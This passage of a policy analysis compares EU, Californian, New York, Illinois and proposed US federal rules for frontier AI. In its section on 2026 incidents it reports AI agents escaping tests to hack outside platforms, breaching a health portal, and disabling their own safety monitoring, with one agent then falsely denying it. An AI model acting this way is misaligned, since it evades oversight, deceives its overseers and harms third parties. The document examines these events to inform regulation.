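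Supporters of self-assessment can point out that the provider signs a legal declaration, keeps a file that authorities can demand, and risks a fine. There are also too few qualified assessors to examine every high-risk system, so requiring outside assessment for all of them could delay harmless products for years. Outside assessment doesn't guarantee compliance either, since providers usually choose and pay the notified body. In 2010, French inspectors discovered that PIP, a French maker of breast implants, was filling them with industrial silicone, even though the German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system.

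These replies show that sending every system to a notified body would be a poor remedy, but not that the authorities will check enough files themselves. The EU said it delayed partly because national authorities were being set up slowly. Each authority could more cheaply inspect a random sample of files every year, and choose the outside tester itself when it has doubts. Companies would then have a reason to do the assessment properly even if most were never inspected.

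### What counts as acceptable

Article 9 allows risks that the provider judges "acceptable", and the Code lets each company set its own risk tiers. Two companies could therefore test equally dangerous models, follow the procedure fully, and reach opposite decisions. The EU also sets no upper limit on risk like the one Britain applies offshore.

The best defence of the Code is that nobody could have written good thresholds in 2025. A fixed number might have become too lax within a year or measured the wrong ability. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers and written reasons at least gives the AI Office something definite to dispute, and over time the Office can compare companies' proposals. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months of enforcement will affect whether providers treat the Code as a serious framework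 or a "voluntary gesture".

That defence depends on the Office using the comparison. If one company treats a model as dangerous when it breaks into three out of ten networks and another waits until it breaks into eight, the Office should ask the second company to justify the difference or adopt the stricter tier. It could then publish the thresholds it has accepted, without the confidential test details, so that companies couldn't quietly loosen them when a rival released a stronger model.

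## California, New York and Illinois: developers write and publish their own safety rules

Under the EU's code of practice, a company sets its own risk tiers but has to defend them to the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois leave more to the developer, which writes and publishes its own safety framework without needing official approval first. The state can fine the developer for not following that framework. California settled on this approach after its governor vetoed a much tougher bill.

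### The bill California vetoed

California state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Developers' duties began before training, and the bill barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

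Eight of California's members of Congress intervened against the bill, which Pho calls an unusual move. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it applied to the largest models even in harmless uses and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He then convened an expert group, and Wiener based SB 53 on the recommendations in its June 2025 report. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch".

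| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, if the developer follows its own framework and publishes a report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully before training starts | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
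| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's written safety plan, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. The most important change was the loss of the release ban, which would have let the state argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release. The state now has to show that the developer broke its own framework, failed to publish or report something, or misled people.

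SB 53's penalties are also much lower than those proposed in SB 1047. If a developer spent $500 million on computing power for a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $50 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, though the number of calculations is an imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenues exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four main duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report with each new model, sending the state assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents.

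Illinois later copied most of this wording into the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In both states the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that then apply;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
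- the response to safety incidents;
- risks from using the model inside the company, including a model that gets around oversight.

"Catastrophic risk" covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human supervision, or evading control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time.

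The report published with each new model must summarise the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A large developer also sends the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Under SB 53, these confidential summaries are the only routine way for officials to learn about models the public hasn't seen.

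Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It carries no prison sentence, unlike the British rule for makers of self-driving vehicles, and doesn't explicitly make withholding information an offence.

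California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent threat to life (California State Assembly, 2025). Smaller developers must also report incidents, but the law sets fines only for large developers.

### Which employees the whistleblower rules protect

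SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give the employee who complained monthly updates on its response.

Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents have these rights. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A network engineer who notices an AI agent connecting to another company's servers may not qualify, because safety isn't that engineer's job.

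California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of the law to the authorities, so "illusion" is too strong. But under SB 53, many dangers involve no breach of the law. If the company made no promise in its framework about containing agents, the engineer might have a real danger to report but no breach. An AI law should protect anyone who works for the developer, including contractors, whether they report a danger or a breach.

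### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendments became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment" with California. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the original act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, much like California's SB 1047, but both states dropped these bans.

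Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The Act's main duties start a year after the rest of it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Supervising office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
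| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Its own whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Developers pay for the office | No | Yes | Yes |

New York's choice of office may be the most important difference. Financial regulators are used to questioning large companies about their internal controls, while emergency agencies know how to respond to a disaster. New York's office can also write regulations, so it could make the duties more precise without a new statute. The levy on developers also lets it hire specialists without competing for state budget money every year.

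RAISE has no whistleblower rules, but New York's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting employees who report a substantial danger to public safety.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois is the only state that makes large developers hire an outside auditor every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had passed a similar clause, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

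The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the unredacted material it reasonably needs. It reports whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any important deviation and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

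An auditor would catch some breaches with little work. If a framework promises a risk tier for every new model, the auditor can list the year's releases and ask the developer for each one's tier. This check would have settled the Midas Project's main allegation against OpenAI, which outsiders can judge only from what the company published.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer followed its own safety framework, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough. A framework with far too high thresholds could pass. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. Illinois does not assign auditors at random, have a second body repeat their work, or even limit how long an auditor can stay with one developer.

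Illinois officials may not see the whole audit. The Act gives them access to the report "with redactions" and lets developers remove trade secrets and security details. Some redaction makes sense in the public version, but the official who decides whether to sue should see the full text.

### The temptation to promise little

These laws turn a company's promises into legal duties, which gives a careful company a reason to promise less. Suppose Company A promises that an outside laboratory will test each new model for four weeks before release, while Company B promises to "involve outside experts where appropriate". If both release a model after one week of outside testing, California can fine Company A up to $1 million but has no obvious case against Company B.

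A company can also withdraw a promise. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that makes an important change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Company A might cut the promised four weeks to one just before a release and explain the change a month later. A law could prevent this by applying a weaker promise only to models whose training starts after the new version is published.

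A developer must cover all ten subjects, but it only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois Act to US securities law, which makes companies disclose risks and leaves investors to judge them. Disclosure is a weaker protection here, because an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can sell the shares, while people who might die in an AI-assisted attack can't opt out of the risk, and most of them will never read the framework.

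Supporters reasonably reply, as AEI's comparison of the three laws does, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Publishing a weak framework is also embarrassing, particularly when a rival's is better. And before these laws, a company could abandon a safety promise without breaking any rule on frontier AI.

### Compliance frameworks and voluntary policies

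OpenAI and Anthropic had published voluntary safety policies before SB 53, and each then wrote a separate document to comply with the law. If the companies were influenced only by the temptation to promise little, the legal documents should be weaker than the voluntary policies.

Nolan and Forlini report that OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's legally binding document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, is broader than the voluntary one in that it adds tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, which the Midas Project pointed out were missing from the voluntary framework.

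The likely reason is European law. The document's headings include "systemic risk identification" and "systemic risk acceptance determination", which are steps in the EU's code of practice, and its four categories are the four risks the code always requires companies to examine. OpenAI seems to have written one document for both California and the EU. If so, California can enforce promises that OpenAI made mainly because of the EU, and a company that ignored the EU code could promise much less.

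Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control over AI. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document, which it said could go beyond what the law requires. The separation lets the company set ambitious goals without risking a fine for missing them. But the public may mistake the better-known voluntary policy for the enforceable framework.

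The ban on false statements partly closes this gap. It covers statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, not only statements about the legal framework. A company could therefore break the law by falsely telling the public that it was following its voluntary policy.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The first incidents to test these laws came from OpenAI. Besides the Hugging Face hack, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government didn't hear about the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

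In October OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

Illinois, using California's wording, recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
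2. a catastrophic risk comes true;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
4. a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's definitions are nearly the same, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The last column below treats all three laws as if they had been in force, although only California's was. The final row is invented.

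| Incident | Does it meet the definition? | Report due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models escape from a test and hack Hugging Face | No, according to California. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception clause could apply. | None |
| An agent breaches the Medicare portal | Probably not, for the same reason. | None |
| Agents weaken their monitoring and one denies it | Possibly. The false denial looks like deception, but the state would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. | If so, 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
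| An escaped agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies | Yes, as a loss of control that caused a death. | The same, but 24 hours if other patients are in imminent danger |

The definition is based on how much harm an incident did, but regulators would find it more useful to know what the model turned out to be capable of. If an agent breaks into a health system and does little damage, the developer's containment has still failed, and the next agent might do far more with the same access.

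SB 1047 would probably have handled incident reporting better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, provided this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed the increase in risk, but the definition did not require anyone to have died. Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have chosen SB 1047, and the events of 2026 support that view on incident reporting.

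Even if California had set a lower threshold, Australia would not have been told about the breach. The Illinois Act lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments or the victim. The law should require developers to report every case in which a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission, and to tell the owner at the same time.

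### The first year in California

The Midas Project alleges at least three breaches of SB 53 because OpenAI made three releases without publishing risk tiers. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. SB 53 binds the company to the newer document, including the promise of tiers, even if OpenAI's reply is an honest account of how it works.

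Even if the allegation is right, the fine depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the three releases counts as one violation, the maximum is $3 million. If each missing tier counts, four categories across three releases make 12 violations, for a maximum of $12 million. Illinois sets a higher penalty for repeat violations, so the totals there would be $7 million and $34 million. Developers with this much at stake in a launch could easily afford any of these fines, so a law should allow fines in proportion to revenue, as the EU does.

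California's November lawsuit over OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents may have more effect. It claims that OpenAI misled the public, which is the kind of conduct SB 53's ban on false statements addresses. It also claims that OpenAI tested models without adequate safeguards. That claim is harder to fit under SB 53, which contains no general duty to have them, so it would depend on what OpenAI had promised or on other laws. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI may defeat both claims.

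*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends the design of SB 53. It argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate too early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets officials check it. The aim is to collect the facts that lawmakers will need for later laws.

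By that standard, the incident threshold is SB 53's worst flaw, because it excluded the July hack. *Trust but Verify* recommends ensuring that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that California increase the number of people who can evaluate models and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It says the state must decide early which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

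Qualified people are scarce, and the same few employers want them. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser had moved to OpenAI.

### California's plans to go further

Newsom has since moved back towards the bill he vetoed. In 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November his administration published recommendations for a stronger law, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would:

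- have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- require independent testing during training and development as well as after release;
- widen incident reporting;
- make developers prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and let the state order a shutdown in an emergency;
- let the state cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

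The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The first recommendation would end the central arrangement of SB 53, under which a company can avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so other people will decide whether the recommendations become law.

OpenAI also wants a stronger SB 53, which it once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposals include monitoring frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). These proposals are sensible and would cover the period when OpenAI's own models escaped. They don't include an outside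 veto over a release, which would be a greater burden on OpenAI.

### Too weak or too burdensome

Critics who find SB 53 too weak blame lobbying. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions after pressure from the technology industry. The removals are easy to confirm from the bill texts, but it is less certain that the stronger versions would have become law, since Newsom had already vetoed one.

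Critics on the other side object to the number of state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law that overrides the states. This objection is strong for AI regulation in general, where the states' laws cover very different subjects, but weaker for frontier models. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently a coordinated set. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and passes the Illinois audit will have met most of the requirements in all three states, and every company classed as large has revenues above $500 million to pay for compliance.

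R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* argues that states copy each other's laws before anyone knows whether they work. Its example is a California rule on labelling AI-generated content, which had spread to other states before Governor Newsom asked the legislature to fix it. The frontier laws have the same problem, but in their case the copied mistake made the rules too weak. Illinois legislators copied California's definition of an incident and sent their bill to their governor in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the escape that exposed the definition's main gap.

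In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone. The Medicare breach partly supports her, because better security on the portal might have kept the agent out. But the portal's operators could not have known that an agent was loose. Only OpenAI could have found out and warned them, and none of the three state laws would have required it to.

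## US federal proposals of 2026: who sets the standard and who can stop a release

The three state laws let a developer release any model once it has published its documents. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, but in 2026 the federal government kept some models from the public using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. Several members of Congress now want a law to govern such decisions. Their bills differ mainly on who decides how safe a model must be and who can stop its release.

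### Stopping models without an AI law

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI in early June 2026. It called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

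A Lawfare article argues that a licensing system developed anyway. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign buyers, but they can also cut off Americans' access to a model, because a company that can't check every online user's nationality may have to withdraw the model for everyone. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on agency rulemaking and court review of agency actions. A company that receives an order has few quick ways to challenge it.

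On 29 September, the government and frontier developers reached a voluntary accord on safety, and on 3 December they agreed deadlines for outside auditors and internal controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Missing that deadline breaks no federal law, but developers have a strong reason to comply with a voluntary request when the government can force their models off the market.

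Companies also have only four weeks to find an auditor. They will probably hire one they already know, which makes independence harder to achieve.

### When nobody publishes the criteria

In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). A hypothetical example shows why that matters. Officials test two models on ten simulated business networks. Company A's model breaks into four and Company B's into five, yet the officials ask A to delay its release and let B go ahead.

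There could be a good reason, such as B's stronger safeguards. The testers might instead have given the two models different amounts of time, or the officials might be annoyed with A. If a published rule said that any model that breaks into four networks needs certain safeguards before release, A or a court could check whether it had them. Without the rule, A doesn't know what to fix, and other developers can't prepare for their own tests. B's customers can't tell whether its model passed a demanding test or an easy one.

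Regulators have good reason to keep test tasks secret. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model on them, and publishing some tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons would help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding the standard a model must meet, so a law should make the regulator publish the risks it tests for, the result that triggers a delay and the time it has to decide. The law should also require the regulator to give the company written reasons and to publish a version that leaves out the dangerous details.

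The practice of 2026 did have the advantage of speed. In June, the Commerce Department found a way to act within days, even though no statute allowed the government to halt a dangerous model. A new law that made the government slower could leave the public worse off, so most of the serious proposals include some kind of emergency power.

### From overriding the states to a federal floor

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding stricter rules, or a floor, which lets them do so. During 2026, the leading proposals for frontier AI moved from a ceiling to a floor.

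The first was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that it would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had federal duties much like those in state laws. They would have had to write and follow plans for dealing with risks before releasing new models, and to report safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates advanced AI. CAISI's standards would have been voluntary.

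The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that the duties applied to developers with revenues above $500 million, the threshold California uses. Those developers would also have needed audits from CAISI-licensed firms.

The draft also addressed the shortage of expert staff. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), it would have raised CAISI's budget from $15 million to $100 million a year and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. If a specialist costs $400,000 a year, the present budget would pay for at most 37 and the larger one for 250, with nothing left in either case for computing power.

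Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter". A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this fast for Congress on any subject. The new bill would have stopped states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside verification, and incident reports. States would have kept their laws on how people use AI, the protection of minors, and what state agencies buy, according to *HR9925*, PolicyRisk's summary of the bill. The Office of Rep. Trahan says this change won the support of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group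 that had objected to the June draft.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators wanted a "duty of care" for AI firms and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would still have overridden state AI laws. By December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a "remarkable shift".

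The last two columns below apply these proposals to the Illinois audit and to California's plan to have the state set safety standards.

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Illinois's yearly audit | California's own safety standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great American AI Act (June) | Overrides laws on model development for three years | A federal audit would replace it | Blocked for three years |
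| FRONTIER Act (July) | Overrides developers' duties in three areas of catastrophic risk | A federal audit would probably replace it | Open to dispute, because standards are not clearly within the three areas |
| The three main bills (December) | Leaves stronger laws standing | Stays if it is stronger than the federal audit | Allowed |

The case for a ceiling is that developers need one set of rules. Londono, commenting on a later Senate framework, accepts that a federal law could help consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. His argument is strongest for decisions about release. A model goes online everywhere at once, so if California banned one, the developer might withdraw it nationwide, and California's officials would have made the decision for every other state.

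The argument is weaker for audits and incident reports, because a company can follow the strictest state's rule without changing its product. Congress could also remove most of the duplication by letting one report to CAISI count in every state, with extra questions only where a state requires them.

The Hugging Face hack is a strong reason to prefer a federal floor, because a floor lets states fix a mistake while Congress is still debating it. If Congress had adopted the states' definition of a safety incident in June and barred states from changing it, no state could now widen it to cover such a hack.

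### Three bills in December

Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Under each bill, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would evaluate advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
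| Who sets the standard | No binding federal standards, so much depends on the developer's own framework | The regulator, when it decides whether to approve a model | The government |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Before release | Outside verification, but no licence | Federal approval | The model must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

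Who does the testing and what standard they use are separate choices, and Congress could combine them differently. For example, it could have government evaluators test against each developer's own framework, though that would lose much of the benefit of their independence.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers and emergency orders

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the fullest picture of how outside verification might lead to a blocked release. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out the verifier's part, and PolicyRisk summarises the orders:

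1. The Commerce Department licenses verification organisations, and each very large developer must hire one.
2. The verifier continuously assesses whether the developer's framework, management and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. It can see unredacted records at any time.
3. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
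4. The Secretary can then suspend or limit the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order lapses after about 45 days.
5. A final order generally lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

Suppose a verifier refers a model on 4 March and the Secretary issues a provisional order the next day. That order would lapse around 19 April. A final order that began then could run until 18 July before it needed renewal.

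Unlike the Illinois auditor, this verifier could report that a developer had fully followed its own framework and that the framework was too weak. But without a binding standard, two verifiers can disagree about what is "acceptable", and a developer has a reason to hire the more lenient one.

The time limits protect companies from indefinite bans that nobody has to justify. But a model can still be dangerous when an order expires. The government has to make its case again every few months, while the developer can wait for an order to lapse.

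The requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent" may cause more trouble. Before the Hugging Face hack, a verifier might have noticed weak containment at OpenAI but could not necessarily have said that a catastrophe was close. The regulator also needs an ordinary power to order repairs, such as better isolation of the test environment, well before a model qualifies for an emergency order.

The emergency power at least covers models that the company hasn't released. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) states its purpose as federal oversight of both development and deployment. This wording would avoid much of the EU's dispute about escapes during testing.

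The July bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days for each of three sets of rules. Europe's late standards show the risk of making legal duties depend on text that another body has not finished writing. A safer statute would include simple interim rules that apply automatically if the department misses a deadline.

### The MONITOR Act's licence

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies and a law requiring every company to accept them. His bill goes further by requiring federal approval before a developer can release an advanced model.

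Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if the regulator had to publish its criteria. A statute that only required approval before release would turn the current approach into law without fixing its main fault, the lack of published criteria.

When the evidence of danger is unclear, a developer that needs a licence must wait until it has satisfied the regulator, whereas under an emergency power the release goes ahead. This difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June because they ran on computers it controlled. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so the last useful time to object to an open-weight model is before its release.

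Congress would also have to decide whether a licence protects the developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device barred most injury claims under state law, because the device statute overrides differing state requirements. The next year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it allowed a patient's claim over an approved drug, where the statute had no such clause for prescription drugs. Even if an AI licensing act leaves stronger state laws in place, it should also say explicitly that approval is no defence when a model causes harm. Otherwise, developers will spend years arguing that it is.

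### The SAFE AI Act's standards and limits on speed

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. According to the announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties, safety frameworks, incident reports and a targeted power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said the bill left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

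Hashim and colleagues consider the later discussion draft the strongest of the three bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, including the company's own staff. The models would have to meet standards the government sets. Testing this early covers the risk from internal use, which a test on release day misses because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it.

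Evaluators who spend years in one company may start to see its problems the way its staff do. For that reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits the inspectors it stations at nuclear plants to seven years at one site. AI evaluators would probably need a much shorter limit and a rule against joining the company soon afterwards.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under this rule, OpenAI would be liable to Hugging Face for the summer's hack even though nobody at OpenAI intended it. Hashim and colleagues single out this liability regime as ambitious. Liability would give developers a reason to fix dangers that the government's standards don't cover, although a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

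The most unusual provision would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require a specified level of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

A limit on inputs might bar a company from training its next model with more than three times the computing power it used for its last one. An inspector could check that from records, but the company could still make the model much more capable by using better algorithms. A limit on capabilities would address the danger more directly, but it would need a test that stays informative as models improve. Human oversight is the hardest of these to define. Under a rule that a person must approve each training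 run, one employee could end up approving hundreds of proposals written by an AI. CAISI would need evidence that the person understood the proposals and sometimes rejected them.

A US limit also does not slow developers abroad. That is a good reason to seek agreements with other countries and to let CAISI loosen a limit quickly, but a weaker reason to have no limit, because an American company's model can escape and harm Americans whatever foreign companies do.

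The Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the draft bill's other measures would start 18 months after it was signed. If the president signed it in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. New evaluators need time to learn the work, but large developers already send incident reports to California. They could send copies to CAISI within weeks, and keep the logs of every serious incident from the day the law passed.

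### The companies' proposals

OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, the day after the executive order and in the same week that Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the blueprint's central idea as "reverse federalism". Under the blueprint, Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and then override the states. CAISI would become the government's leading institution for frontier AI.

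This would have suited OpenAI, since it would have replaced several sets of rules with one and stopped states from adding more. It would also have extended duties that then existed in only a few states to the whole country, and given CAISI more authority to check compliance. But OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, one of those state laws, which suggests that the company no longer considers it sufficient.

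Anthropic circulated a draft bill among lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. More broadly, Hashim complains that a company known for its concern about safety put its business interests first, and that a weak law could block a stronger one for years.

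A law can weaken the government's position if it replaces a broad power with a narrow one. Officials who could once act under export controls might have to meet the new statute's conditions first, and courts would hold them to those conditions. But the government used its current power in June without published criteria, so a narrower power isn't necessarily worse. If the conditions were clear and officials could meet them within days, the public would lose little and companies would gain a fair procedure. If officials had to prove an imminent catastrophe before they could delay a launch, Hashim's criticism would be right.

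Anthropic had lost two models to an export order, so it knew better than most companies how much harm an unpredictable regulator can do. That experience is a legitimate reason for it to want limits on the power to stop a release, but also a reason to treat the limits it proposes with caution. Congress could keep the proposal's fair procedure and reject its high burden of proof.

### What outside groups ask for

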